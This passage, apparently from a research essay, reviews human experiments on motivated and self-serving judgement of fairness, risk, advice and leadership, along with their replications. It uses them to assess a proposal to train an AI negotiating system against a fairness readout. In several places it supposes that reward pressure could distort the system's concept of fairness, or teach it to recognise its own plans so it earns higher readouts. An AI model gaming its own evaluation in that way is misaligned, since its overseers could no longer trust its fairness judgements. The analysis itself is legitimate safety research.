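Ahumada, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors*, repeated the experiment at the University of Pittsburgh. They chose a sample large enough to give a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. The table shows by how many percentage points a trade-off raised or lowered the average value of each lottery.

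| Lottery | Exley (57 students) | Ahumada and colleagues (56 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the charity | −9.8 | −4.7 |
| Pays the student | +5.3 | +2.1 |

The charity result held up at about half its original size, but the result for students' own lotteries did not, since the difference of 2.1 points could easily be due to chance. This also weakens Exley's reply about distrust, which relied on the students' greater tolerance of risk to themselves.

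In their replication, Ahumada and colleagues replaced the Red Cross with a local children's hospital, read out an appeal for it and cut the number of lists from 30 to 17. Fewer participants refused to give at any price, perhaps because the hospital was a more attractive cause. People who want to give have less need for an excuse, so the change of charity might account for part of the decline.

Garcia, Massoni and Villeval (2019), in *Ambiguity and Excuse-Driven Behavior in Charitable Giving*, used the same method and found nearly the reverse. Their participants clearly became more tolerant of risk to themselves when the charity stood to gain, but the evidence that they exaggerated risk to the charity was weaker. All three experiments show some self-serving shift, but they differ in which lotteries it affects. A modest bias in how people weigh risk seems likely, though its size and exact form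 remain uncertain.

The replications also cast doubt on the idea that some people are generally more prone to making excuses. Exley had found larger shifts among students who, in a separate task, declined free information about whether their choice would hurt the charity. Ahumada and colleagues did not find this connection, and the association in their data was slightly in the opposite direction. They suggest that people might be able to make only a limited number of excuses to the same observer in a short time. If the bias is instead specific to each kind of judgement, a person who shows no bias on one test could still show it on another.

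### When nobody knows the odds

Vague odds should give a biased judge more room to reach a self-serving conclusion than stated odds do. Haisley and Weber (2010) tested this by having people choose between a fairer division of money and a more selfish one, in which the other person received a lottery over small prizes. The odds of that lottery were known in some versions and unknown in others. People chose more selfishly when the odds were unknown.

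*A Model of Justification* reports that people preferred known odds when Haisley and Weber had them choose directly between the two kinds of lottery. By their own usual standard, then, unknown odds made the selfish option worse for the other person, yet they chose it more often. The comparison with a choice that involved no stake is needed to show bias, because a difference between known and unknown odds alone could reflect a taste for unknown odds.

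Haisley and Weber also asked the people dividing the money to estimate what the other person could expect to receive. These estimates were less accurate when the odds were unknown. Garcia and colleagues point out that people gave the estimates after making their decisions, so the estimates may reflect self-serving memory of the choice rather than the reasoning that led to it.

Garcia and colleagues used lotteries whose probability was stated, known only to lie within a range, or completely unknown. People gave less when the odds were unclear, but after allowing for an ordinary dislike of unclear odds, the researchers found that the excuse effect was no larger than with stated probabilities. Vagueness may therefore matter less than Haisley and Weber's results suggest. It is also harder to argue that a precise evaluative concept would be safe from distortion, since people seem able to distort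 their response even to a stated probability.

### Fairness and blame

In a 2007 experiment by the psychologists Valdesolo and DeSteno, participants had to assign one of two tasks to themselves and the other to a stranger. Jones (2011) describes the easy task as a brief survey and a photo game, ten minutes in all, and the hard one as 45 minutes of logic puzzles and mental rotation. Participants could make the assignment themselves or let a random procedure decide. Northeastern University (2007), where both researchers worked, reports that about 88% gave themselves the easy task without using the random procedure.

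On a seven-point scale of fairness, people who had done this rated their own behaviour at about 4, while people who watched a stranger do the same thing rated it at about 3. Different participants gave the two ratings. In a follow-up, the averages were 4.5 and 3.1, and Begley reports in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* that the gap disappeared when people had to memorize digits while judging.

The two groups were not perfectly matched, because only people willing to take the easy task could rate themselves for taking it. The observers presumably included some who would have acted fairly and may have had stricter standards. But this difference can explain only part of the gap. If 12% of observers gave the lowest rating of 1 and the rest gave the same 4 that people gave themselves, the observers' average would still be about 3.6.

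Participants also knew more about themselves than about the stranger. An observer would not know, for example, that someone chose the short task because they had a bus to catch. Some of the leniency could therefore come from this extra knowledge rather than from a wish to look good, as it could when people claim too much credit for shared work. The participants also did not describe their behaviour as fair. A rating of 4 is the midpoint of the scale, so their concept of fairness still responded to the problem, but less strongly.

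The larger difficulty is that the original findings did not replicate when Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel repeated the experiment online with 610 Americans, in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* (2024). The original had 76 participants. Robertson and colleagues sorted people into groups with arbitrary labels, as Valdesolo and DeSteno had done in part of their experiment. After excluding people who had volunteered for the hard task, they found that participants generally thought even members of the other group had behaved as fairly as they had themselves.

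Some changes in the procedure could have reduced the effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy* explains that participants first talked in an online chat that included members of both groups, so the person they judged may have seemed less of a stranger. The tasks lasted 8 and 20 minutes, so the unfair choice burdened the other person less than in the original study. Still, a leniency that disappears under such small changes is weak support for the claim that self-interest reliably biases judgements of fairness. The bargaining experiments are better evidence because they repeatedly found large gaps between opposing sides.

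*Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* reports that 61 participants chose between earning more money and delivering fewer electric shocks, sometimes to themselves and sometimes to an anonymous person. At least a week later, the same participants rated how blameworthy someone else was for taking the more profitable and more harmful option. The researchers reused the choices the participants had faced, without telling them. Many participants blamed others for the kind of choice they had made themselves.

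Because both stages used the same options, differences in the facts cannot explain the inconsistency. The study compares what people did with how they judged others, but it leaves out how they judged themselves. Some may have taken the money knowing that they deserved blame. A reward based on the concept might work well for a system that behaved like them.

### Mistakes that pay

*Motivated Errors* (Exley and Kessler, 2024) reports three sets of experiments, with thousands of participants, that tested whether people make clear mistakes, such as judging that adding zero changes a total, more often when the mistakes favour them. These mistakes leave no room for reasonable disagreement, unlike judgements about how much a 5% risk should matter or how unfair it is to take the easier task.

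Suppose a participant can either keep some money or have the researchers send 50 cents to each of two charities. The researchers then add a line saying that a third charity will receive 0 cents. The total is still a dollar, so the extra line should make no difference, but Quartz reports that participants were more likely to keep the money when the offer included a zero. Exley and Kessler conclude that people only act as if they cannot add zero "when doing so can rationalize selfish decisions".

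The other experiments used harder problems that people often get wrong even without a motive. In one, participants could neglect correlation, which means treating overlapping information as independent and so counting some of it twice. Another concerned anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first number one sees. Participants anchored more when doing so left them better off.

The evidence that people can do the task comes from versions in which the participant's own money was not at stake. It shows that people in general can handle the zero correctly, but not that each person who got it wrong would have got it right without a stake. It is still a stronger test of competence than the judges' and spectators' opinions in the bargaining experiments, because this task has a correct answer.

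It is less clear whether these were mistakes. A participant who kept the money may have miscalculated, may have known the total and used the zero as a pretext, or may have disliked seeing a charity get nothing. An earlier experiment by Exley and Kessler (2017) gives some support to the last possibility. Participants chose among bundles of donations to state chapters of a charity, and adding a zero made a bundle less popular even when none of the money could go to the participant. The effect was larger than that of adding a real donation that raised the total by a third. Self-serving motives strengthened the reaction to zeros.

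In that experiment, the zero drew attention to a missed donation, which might put off even a sincere donor. People therefore make some errors with zeros even when they have no stake, and only the additional reaction when their own money is involved is evidence of motivated reasoning. Self-interest may often work this way, by enlarging an existing weakness. A learning system with a slightly unreliable concept of fairness would then be at more risk from reward pressure than one with a sound concept, because training could enlarge the existing error.

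The task also gave no corrective feedback, since a participant who treated the zero as a reason to refuse simply kept more money. The experiments therefore show that people can fail to use an everyday ability when failing to use it earns them money, but they do not show that the ability itself has deteriorated.

In *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister reran the original analysis and reproduced every reported result exactly, though they criticized the poorly annotated code and ambiguous variable names. This confirms that the published figures follow from the data, but only a new experiment could show whether other participants would behave the same way.

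## Experiments that ask whether attention, belief or report is biased

Someone who keeps the money because of an added zero may be mistaken, inattentive or pretending, and the choice alone doesn't show which. To tell these apart, researchers hold the stake fixed and vary something else, such as how much attention people can spare, how much a correct answer pays, or when people learn what they stand to gain.

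| Intervention | Reasoning behind it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Mental load, such as memorizing digits while judging | If the bias takes effort, load should weaken it | Load may change the judgement instead of exposing it |
| Payment for accuracy | People who only say what suits them should stop when it costs them money | Payment may also make people look harder at the evidence |
| Order of information | A stake cannot influence an evaluation that people finished before they knew of it | People may stick to a first judgement just to be consistent |
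| Response models and brain imaging | A bias in perception should alter how evidence builds up and how the brain responds to the image | Eye movements and preparing to answer can alter both |

### Judging under mental load

In 2007, Valdesolo and DeSteno ran an experiment on people who gave themselves the easier of two tasks. Their 2008 follow-up, which had 94 participants according to Begley, tested whether judging oneself leniently takes mental effort. The gap between people's average ratings of themselves (4.5) and of a stranger (3.1) disappeared when they had to memorize digits.

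According to Northeastern University (2008), the mind is "just as sensitive to our own transgressions", and the bias comes from rationalizing them. If so, the distortion lies in how people apply the concept of fairness to their own case, and it arises at a late stage that takes mental effort. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel drew a similar lesson in *Working to Ignore Our Vice* (2008). He suspects that moral reflection sometimes improves behaviour and sometimes only strengthens people's excuses, and he thought this experiment fitted the second possibility.

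We can conclude that load uncovers a sound underlying judgement only if load removes the rationalizing and changes nothing else. *A devil on each shoulder* reports that load weakened self-control in smokers who had no craving and strengthened it in smokers who had one. Deliberation apparently helped the first group to resist and the second to give in. Load can therefore remove a correction as easily as a bias, and because the quick response that remains depends on the person's state, there is no special reason to treat it as what they really think.

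Load might also keep people from recalling facts. If holding the digits in memory makes someone forget a real excuse, such as a bus to catch, they will rate themselves lower even though their original leniency was not self-flattery.

Careless answers are a less likely explanation. If load had made half the participants tick the midpoint of the scale, the two averages would have moved to 4.25 and 3.55, and half the gap would have remained. The small sample is a bigger worry. Dividing 94 people evenly among four groups leaves about 23 in each. If ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two such groups would have a margin of error of about 0.9, so a gap more than half as large as the original could have gone undetected.

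*Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* did not find the leniency that cognitive load is supposed to remove, though it did not test load. Researchers also disagree about how quick judgement affects hypocrisy. Du and colleagues (2019) proposed that people who judge intuitively hold more flexible standards, which would make them more hypocritical. The load result is consistent with the idea that people's first judgement is intact, but is far from proving it.

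### Learning the commission before or after judging

Changing the order of information interferes less with thinking. Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) had advisers recommend one of two products to a client and paid them a commission for recommending a particular one. Some advisers learned about the commission before evaluating the products, while others learned about it after evaluating them but before making their recommendation.

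When they gave their advice, both groups knew the same facts and stood to gain the same amount, so an adviser willing to mislead a client for money could have done so in either group. Yet advisers who knew about the commission from the start recommended the commissioned product more often. The extra bias must have arisen while they were evaluating the products, or because they evaluated them less. Any bias among advisers who learned about the commission later is a better measure of how readily people give advice they don't believe.

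The mock lawsuit also varied when people learned their role, but a plaintiff has an argument to prepare as well as money to win, while an adviser has only a commission to gain. The advice experiment is therefore closer to reward pressure, and it gives some reason to think that a stake can bias an evaluation even when the person doesn't have to argue for a side.

The experiment doesn't show how learning about the commission early changes the advice. Advisers who knew about it early may have made a biased judgement, weighing the products' merits in its favour. They may equally have looked at the products only briefly, and so never formed an opinion that their advice could contradict. Advisers who learned about it later had already formed an opinion, so recommending the other product would have felt like lying. On this second reading, early knowledge of the commission lets people avoid forming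 an inconvenient judgement and need not distort one.

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023) asked whether people know that the order matters. In experiments with more than 9,000 participants, they let advisers say whether they preferred to see their commission first or assess quality first. Over 40% wanted to see the commission first, even when this cost them something, and 30% wanted to assess quality first. The researchers then randomized whether advisers got their preferred order, to separate the effect of the order from differences between the advisers who preferred each one.

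Advisers who wanted to protect their judgement by assessing quality first gave less selfish advice when they got to do so, while those who had asked to see the commission first gave more selfish advice when they got their wish. Outsiders could predict these effects, so many people seem to have some understanding of how their judgement goes wrong, even if they can't detect the error while making it.

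Some advisers who asked to see the commission first may have wanted to save effort. An adviser who has already decided to take the money only needs to find out which product pays the commission and can ignore the rest. Recommending that product poses a dilemma only when a signal about quality favours the other one. The adviser then has to accept the signal, discount it or find a convenient reading of it. Advisers could prefer to see the commission first because they want to do any of these things, or because they want to avoid the signal altogether.

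### Paying people to be right

Paying people for accuracy should strengthen their wish to be correct relative to their wish to reach a particular conclusion, and it should stop them from reporting beliefs they don't hold. The mock lawsuit experiment offered a bonus for accurately predicting the judge's award, and the two sides' predictions still differed.

*The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (Zimmermann, 2020) reports an experiment in which participants took an intelligence test, learned how they compared with a few of the others, and estimated their own standing either immediately or a month later. Bad news lowered these estimates at first, but the effect faded, while good news had a lasting effect. People also remembered bad news less well than good news, and paying them for accuracy reduced the bias.

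People accepted the bad news on the first day, when they had as much reason to pretend to be clever as they did later, so the fading points to memory rather than pretence. If money can bring the news back to mind, the memory was not lost, and people apparently don't search very hard for it until they have a reason to. This biases which evidence they attend to, but their idea of what it means to be clever can still be sound. Some may have remembered the result all along and preferred not to admit it until they were paid, so the later estimates could still reflect biased reporting.

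Zimmermann's result gives reason to doubt that corrective feedback will keep a concept accurate. The participants received accurate information and used it properly, then drifted back toward their earlier beliefs. They learned they were wrong, but the error had no later consequences for them. A partner's refusal that loses the negotiating system a contract would presumably have a more lasting effect than a number on a screen, but it might have to happen more than once.

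*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) used much simpler judgements, which had right answers. In each round, participants saw a pattern and said which of two kinds it was. If it was the threatening kind, they had a one-in-three chance of an electric shock or a loss of money within the next eight seconds. Their answer did not affect that chance, so a person who wanted the most money should have reported what they saw. The researchers kept switching which kind was threatening, so that a habit of answering "left" or "blue" would cancel out.

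| Participants | Task | Threat | Low and high bonus for accuracy | Accuracy lost on threatening patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Which way a briefly shown grating tilts | Electric shock | €1, €20 | 4.1 points |
| 221 | The same | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | £0.10, £8 | 16.5 points |
| 426 | Which way eight gratings tilt overall | Loss of £1 | £0.05, £10 | 4.3 points |
| 407 | Whether most of 100 dots are red or blue | Loss of £1 | £0.05, £10 | 8.5 points |

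Across all four experiments, people identified 78.1% of the safe patterns and 69.8% of the threatening ones. Guessing would have given 50%, so the threat removed almost a third of their advantage over guessing. Some people were consistently more prone to this than others. Participants' bias in one half of the rounds correlated at about 0.5 with their bias in the other half.

Engelmann and colleagues had predicted the size of the bias with a small model. In the model, a person first forms an honest belief about the pattern and then shifts it, balancing relief from anxiety against a poorer chance of the bonus and the mental strain of believing against the evidence. The difference in confidence between safe and threatening patterns should then be

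W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

where σ is how much the person suffers from anticipation, q is the chance that a threatening pattern leads to a shock, Z is how bad the shock is, M is the bonus, and λ is the strain of self-deception, which is greater when the pattern is clear. Wishful thinking should therefore grow with the threat and shrink with the bonus and with clearer patterns.

Only the prediction about clarity held up in every experiment. With the shocks, the bias was about 8 points for the hardest patterns and 2.5 for the others. Raising the bonus had no detectable effect in the first three experiments, even when it became 200 times larger. That result could fit the model if λ were very large, because the evidence rather than the money would then limit the bias. But W should still increase in proportion to Z, and a loss fifty times larger raised the bias by only 2.7 points, which could be chance.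 Participants' reported anxiety rose only from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale, so the larger loss may not have felt nearly fifty times worse. Even so, the participants do not seem to have been weighing the benefits and drawbacks of a false belief.

A higher bonus reduced wishful thinking only in the dot task, because participants there had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. Even then, it did so only among those who worked harder and became more accurate. The bonus worked indirectly, by leading these participants to gather better evidence.

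Deliberate misreporting is an unlikely explanation for the bias, because a participant who recognized a threatening pattern and called it safe would have given up a chance of €20 for nothing. Engelmann and colleagues also found evidence against the explanation that participants superstitiously felt that naming the threat would bring it about. In the shock experiment, they also paid people to state their confidence honestly, and the stated beliefs were about as biased as the answers. An automatic reluctance to choose the frightening answer remains possible, and it would be a bias in responding even though nobody intended to deceive.

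Other studies disagree about whether paying people for accuracy reduces bias. Engelmann and colleagues cite Simmons and Massey (2012), who offered football fans up to $50 for accuracy, but the fans' optimism about their own team persisted. Several other experiments also found that payment had no effect, whereas Zimmermann found that it helps. The dot experiment suggests that payment helps when more effort can improve accuracy. People can search their memory harder, but a fan can't find out next week's score by trying harder. A study of debaters fits this explanation less well, because payment did not reduce their self-persuasion, although they could presumably have given the other side more thought.

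Wishful thinking also depends on how an outcome is framed. In a fifth experiment, with 600 people, Engelmann and colleagues described the same kind of monetary outcome as either a loss or a gain, and found wishful thinking for losses but pessimism for gains. They suspect that anxiety drives wishful thinking, which would explain why earlier laboratory studies, nearly all of them about gains, had such mixed results. If so, this part of the human evidence transfers poorly to a system trained by reward, because a large readout of "fair" is a gain for the system and nobody has shown that a small one causes it anything like anxiety.

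### Whether people see what they want to see

People may also perceive the evidence itself differently when they have a stake in it. Leong, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying motivated seeing*, showed 30 people images that blended a face with a scene and asked which was stronger. Before each image, a supposed teammate bet 40 cents on the answer. The participant won 40 cents if the bet was right and lost 40 cents if it was wrong, regardless of their own answer. They also earned 10 cents for each correct answer.

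People tended to report seeing what the bet made them hope for. Reading "face" might itself make someone readier to see a face, so in other rounds an opponent placed the bet and the participant profited when it failed. In those rounds, people's reports were biased against the word they had just read. Participants with a stronger bias earned less, and a second group of 28 people behaved the same way.

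Leong and colleagues used a drift-diffusion model to find the source of the bias. The model treats a decision as a running tally that starts between two boundaries, here "face" and "scene", and moves as evidence arrives. The person answers when the tally reaches a boundary. The tally starts closer to "face" if the person is inclined towards that answer before the image appears, and it moves towards "face" faster if they perceive more of the face than is there. The two biases affect response times differently, so researchers can estimate them separately.

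The model that allowed biases in both the starting point and the speed of the tally fitted best. Most of the improvement came from the bias in speed, and the evidence for a shifted starting point was borderline. The brain scans seemed consistent with these results. Leong and colleagues measured how closely activity in visual areas resembled the brain's usual response to faces or to scenes, and found that it shifted towards whichever the participant wanted to see.

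That measurement is a close human counterpart of a probe, because both infer a category from a pattern of internal activity without asking the subject anything. If motivation shifts that activity, researchers can't avoid the bias just by bypassing what people say, and an accurate readout would record a distorted perception. *A neurocomputational account of motivated seeing* defends this interpretation and argues that motivation biases both perception and action, through different neural systems.

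In *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026) reject the claim that motivation biases perception. They argue that neither modelling decisions as a tally of evidence nor measuring brain activity isolates perception. A tendency to favour one answer can grow while a person is deciding, which would look like a faster tally. The tally also speeds up in studies where rewards affect movements and no one is judging an image. Activity in the relevant brain areas changes with where people look and with the need to give an answer.

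One experiment used eye movements to measure perceived speed, because when people follow a moving dot, the speed of their gaze closely matches the speed they perceive. Twenty participants followed two dots in turn and said which had moved faster. Correctly choosing one dot paid 10 cents, and correctly choosing the other paid 1 cent. Participants' answers shifted strongly towards the better-paid dot, by 1.75 on the researchers' index of bias, but their eye movements barely shifted, by 0.04.

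This is good evidence that people's answers can differ from what their eyes register, but the payments make it a poor test of Leong's result. A participant who thinks it 70% likely that the badly paid dot was faster would earn 0.7 cents on average by naming it and 3 cents by naming the other. Leaning towards the better-paid answer is therefore sensible and needs no motivated reasoning. In Leong's experiment, the bet paid the same whatever people answered, so they had no such incentive. With 20 people, the eye measurements were also too imprecise to rule out a shift of up to about 0.96, more than half of the shift in the answers.

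Wolf and colleagues have a stronger argument based on where people look. With blended images like Leong's, people's gaze shifted about a third of a second before their perception switched between face and house. When the researchers fixed people's gaze between the eyes of the face, an image that was 43% face looked evenly balanced, but when they fixed it on a feature of the house, the image had to be 49% face. People who hope for a face may look at the eyes and really see more face, because they take in more of it. The distortion would then lie in the evidence they attend to. Wolf and colleagues did not pay anyone to want a face in these trials, so they showed that gaze could produce Leong's effect, but not that it did.

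In Engelmann's first experiment, tilted gratings appeared for 150 milliseconds, which is less time than people normally need to move their eyes to a new target. Differences in gaze are therefore a poor explanation for the bias in how people judged the gratings. Some bias seems to arise even when everyone gets the same visual input, though this bias may still be in how they respond.

People can also bias the evidence by choosing when to stop collecting it. Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, let people sample information until they were ready to say whether they were in a profitable or a costly situation. Participants could not change the situation and did best by being accurate, but they stopped sooner, and with a smaller share of supporting evidence, when the answer was the one they wanted. Someone who stops this way could interpret every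 sample correctly and still end up too optimistic.

### What makes the bias smaller

Clear evidence reduces bias most reliably on questions of fact. Exley's students knew the exact odds of a charity's lottery and still discounted it, and Garcia and colleagues found that vague odds did not make the excuses worse. Perhaps a clear pattern settles what a person should believe, while an exact probability still leaves them to decide how much it matters. Similarly, the negotiating system may have exact figures for a 70–30 split, but those figures don't settle whether the split is fair.

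Judging before learning of the stake also limits the harm, and designers could try to copy this by having the system assess a contract with the parties' names removed and revealing which side it represents only after taking the readout. But the system usually wrote the plan it is judging and might recognize it. If recognizing the plan led to higher readouts, training would reward the system for identifying its stake before judging, much as over 40% of Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's advisers chose to look at the commission first.

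Payment for accuracy, when it reduces bias, does so by making people think harder, while mental load appears to reduce bias by preventing them from thinking. These findings can both be right if the effect of thinking depends on what people have to think about. Someone who thinks harder while counting dots finds more dots, but someone reflecting on why they took the easy task has nothing to count and mostly finds reasons for the choice. The students who listed the weaknesses of their own case had 27 pages of testimony to search, and the extra thought brought the two sides closer together.

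## Experiments on whether the bias spreads to other cases

The mock lawsuit did not show whether the plaintiffs overvalued only their own claim or came to favour injured motorcyclists in general. The argument from human bias depends on the distortion being local, so it matters how people who have judged in their own favour then judge other cases.

People's bias might end once they no longer have a stake in the judgment, as it did for Exley's students when their own money was not an option. It might instead persist on the same item, so that someone keeps overvaluing a claim or a product after they have nothing left to gain. Or it might spread to new items and other people, in which case it is no longer local.

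### Private valuations of a company

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people can drop a partisan view when they are paid to be accurate. They put 112 people into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and gave all four the same information about a company for sale. The buyer and the seller publicly stated what the company was worth, and the agents endorsed their client's figure or suggested changes. Each agent also wrote a valuation that only the experimenters would see, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 if their private valuation came within $3 million of that figure.

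The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. In a follow-up with another 112 people, the agents' averages were $16.5 million and $11.3 million. The sellers and buyers also gave private valuations in the follow-up, and these were further apart than their agents', at $18.4 million and $11.0 million.

The agents seem to have believed their figures. In the follow-up, 57% of them bet that their figures were within $1.5 million of the professors', though only 25% were. They knew that their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much. In the original experiment, the buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by $130,000 on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'.

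How the agents were paid made no clear difference. Some got a flat $9, some got more the better their client did, and some could hope for future business from the client. But with only about nine agents for each combination of side and pay, the experiment could have detected only a large difference. Moore and colleagues also found, as in Spamann's classroom, that having a side was enough to bias people who had no money at stake. In their study of 130 professional auditors, those who imagined that a company had hired them approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% when they imagined working for an outside investor.

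Everyone in the negotiations valued the same company, so an agent who overvalued it might still have judged a different one soundly. The agents had just worked through their client's figures and the arguments supporting those figures. If these were still on their minds when they wrote the private valuation, the bias could be strong for this company and absent for any other.

### Advice after a bonus has ended

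Chen and Gesche (2016), in *Persistent bias in advice-giving*, removed the incentive after the first recommendation. Their advisers recommended one of three gambles to a client who did not know the odds. Option A was so risky that only someone who enjoys risk should have wanted it. One group of advisers earned a small bonus for recommending A, and a control group did not. All the advisers then chose a gamble for themselves and advised a second client, with no bonus for either decision.

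More than half of the advisers offered a bonus recommended A to the first client, while almost nobody in the control group did. When choosing for themselves, slightly under 10% of the control group took A, and the advisers offered the bonus were almost three times as likely to do so. The researchers' own summary, *Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice* (2016), reports that the advisers offered the bonus also recommended A to the second client in 30% of cases, while the control group almost never did.

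An adviser who chooses option A for themselves bears the risk, so they are doing more than misleading a client. Chen and Gesche suggest that if these advisers had switched to a safer option, they would have seen that the bonus had influenced their first recommendation. On this account, they came to regard A as the better choice to avoid seeing themselves as corruptible. But some may have stuck with A out of pride, without thinking it was a good choice.

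Much of the bias ended when the bonus did, and the share of advisers recommending A fell from more than half to less than a third. The remaining bias carried over to a new client, but the three gambles were the same. The researchers would have needed different gambles to test whether the advisers had become more tolerant of risk in general.

### Dividing money between strangers

Konow (2000), in *Fair Shares*, had people divide money first between themselves and a partner, and then between other people. Students worked in pairs, in separate rooms, and each put ten fundraising letters into envelopes. One partner earned the pair 55 to 75 cents per letter and the other 25 to 45 cents. Konow told the students in their instructions that the difference was completely arbitrary. The partner with the higher rate, whom economists call the dictator, then decided alone how to divide the total.

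The dictators then received a flat $3 for an unexpected second task, which was to divide two strangers' earnings between them. One stranger earned at the dictator's own pay rate and the other at the former partner's. Dictators who had taken extra money while knowing it was unfair had no reason to favour the better-paid stranger, but those who had come to believe that people with a higher rate deserve a larger share would favour that stranger too.

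Konow also paid people who had never had a stake a fixed fee to divide money between strangers. When only the rates differed, 87.5% of them split the money exactly equally. When the rates were equal but one stranger had prepared more letters, they divided it roughly in proportion to the work. After Konow revised the form, 79% divided it exactly in proportion. People with nothing to gain evidently agreed on what was fair and could tell effort from luck.

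The table shows the average share that went to the person with the higher rate.

| Who divided the money | For themselves | For strangers |
|---|---|---|
| People who never had a stake | – | 50.8% |
| All 36 dictators | 59.2% | 55.8% |
| Dictators who had taken more than half | 73.2% | 59.1% |

The decisions of 31 dictators fitted one of the patterns that Konow's theory allows. Fourteen divided equally both times, and five took extra for themselves but treated the strangers equally. The other twelve took extra for themselves and also favoured the better-paid stranger, nine of them by exactly as much as they had favoured themselves. One of the twelve wrote afterwards, "I can judge fairly in situations where I am not affected by the decision."

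To estimate how much of the unfairness came from self-deception, Konow divided the excess over half that each person gave the stranger by the excess they took for themselves. Someone who took 80% and gave the stranger 65% would score 15/30, or one half. The average score among the unfair dictators was 57%. The group averages in the table produce a lower figure, 9.1/23.2 or about 39%, probably because they give more weight to people who kept nearly everything. Almost a quarter of the unfair dictators doubted that their partner existed, and these sceptics tended to take all the money and then treat the strangers equally.

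Some dictators may have repeated their first decision only to look consistent, because the experimenter knew who they were and they had just spent five minutes explaining their choice on a questionnaire. But the dictators gave the stranger more when the stranger's arbitrary rate was higher, by about nine percentage points between the lowest rate and the highest. The amounts they had taken for themselves showed no such trend, which suggests that their view had really changed and they weren't simply copying their first answer. However, the estimate for the first round is too imprecise to rule out the same trend there.

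The strangers were also in the same position as the dictator and the partner. A dictator who had convinced themselves that someone with a higher rate deserves more could apply that belief directly to the strangers. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have been any less fair in a dispute about something like housework, where they couldn't use that excuse.

### Defining a good leader as someone like oneself

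A definition of "leader" applies to far more cases than a rule about pay for letters. *Self-Serving Prototypes of Social Categories* (Dunning, Perie and Story, 1991) reports six studies in which people treated their own attributes as central to desirable social concepts. Those who called themselves ambitious and persistent thought these qualities more important in a leader than other people did, while friendly people put more weight on friendliness.

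This helps explain how most people can think they are above average. In a 1977 survey, 94% of college professors said they did above-average work. Nearly all of them could be right by their own definitions if some were thinking of teaching and others of research. Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg found in 1989 that people overrated themselves on traits they could define in many ways, but not on traits with clear criteria, such as punctuality. Behavioral Scientist's *How to Remedy “Better-than-Average” Effects* recommends clear definitions, and gives the example of a father who thinks good driving means caution and a son who thinks it means quick reactions.

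The father's bias also affects how he judges other people. He defines good driving in a way that suits him and applies that definition to everybody, so he marks down his son and would mark down any other driver with fast reactions and little caution. If he had kept an ordinary definition and simply overlooked his own faults, he would have rated a stranger with the same faults lower than himself. In follow-up studies in 1992, Dunning and Cohen found that people do use their self-serving definitions to judge others.

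Such definitions need not come from a wish to feel good. City driving and country driving demand different skills, and people may sincerely generalize from whichever kind they know. A successful student can reasonably treat their own habits as a model for success. Story and Dunning (1998) propose an explanation of this kind in *The More Rational Side of Self-Serving Prototypes*, based on the feedback people get from success and failure.

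Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995), in *A New Look at Motivated Inference*, therefore assigned the motive at random. In the first of three experiments, 32 students expected either to play a therapist in front of a group or to watch. They read about a successful therapist and rated how much each of six features, such as her grades or being the youngest child, contributed to her success. The students who expected to play a therapist rated the features they shared with her 0.47 standard deviations higher than the features they did not share. The observers showed no such preference.

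In the second experiment, 24 students took a test that the experimenters had made either easy or very hard, and then judged which features of a stranger had helped the stranger's marriage last. Students who had failed the test favoured the features they shared with the stranger by 0.67 standard deviations, and those who had succeeded by only 0.11. Losing confidence because of the test had affected how students judged the marriage.

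The third experiment tested whether this changes how people rate others. One to two weeks beforehand, 20 students had marked which traits described them and which did not. After passing or failing the same kind of test, they rated invented strangers on leadership, creativity and other qualities. Students who had failed rated a stranger with their own traits above one with the opposite traits, while those who had succeeded did not. Because the students had described themselves before the test, they could not have adjusted their self-descriptions in response to the result. *Idiosyncratic trait definitions* similarly reports that when experimenters induced people to describe themselves more flatteringly, people tended to do so by revising what the trait meant.

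These experiments were small, and the students still had something at stake when they judged the strangers. Saying that a leader needs persistence flatters anyone who thinks of themselves as persistent, even if the leader is somebody else. The failure may have changed the students' concept of leadership, or it may have given them a reason to flatter themselves whenever a judgement allowed it. To find out which, researchers would have to restore the students' confidence and then ask them about the strangers again. If the bias disappeared, the failure had probably not changed the concept for long.

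### How far the bias travels

| Pattern | Main evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The bias ends with the stake | Exley's students valued the charity's lotteries normally when their own money was not an option | They had no earlier decision to defend |
| The bias persists on the same item | Moore and colleagues' agents and Chen and Gesche's advisers | People may be trying to look consistent, or may still have one-sided arguments in mind |
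| The bias reaches new items or other people | Konow's dictators and Dunning and colleagues' students | Small samples, and strangers who closely resembled the judge |

The best-supported finding is that the bias persists on the same item. In two experiments, the agents' private valuations differed widely even though they were paid for accuracy, and the advisers still preferred option A after the bonus no longer applied. It is plausible but less certain that the bias spreads to judgments about other people. Konow's experiment is the most direct test, because the same people judged their own case and then a stranger's, but it included only 36 dictators.

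The patterns can also occur together. Konow's group included both people who were unfair only to their own partner and people who carried the bias over to strangers. Having to justify a decision may make the bias spread. Exley's students went from one list of choices to the next, while Konow's dictators wrote down their reasons before they judged the strangers. Nobody has shown that writing the reasons caused the spread, but an experimenter could easily test this by leaving out the questionnaire.

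### What spread means for the proposal

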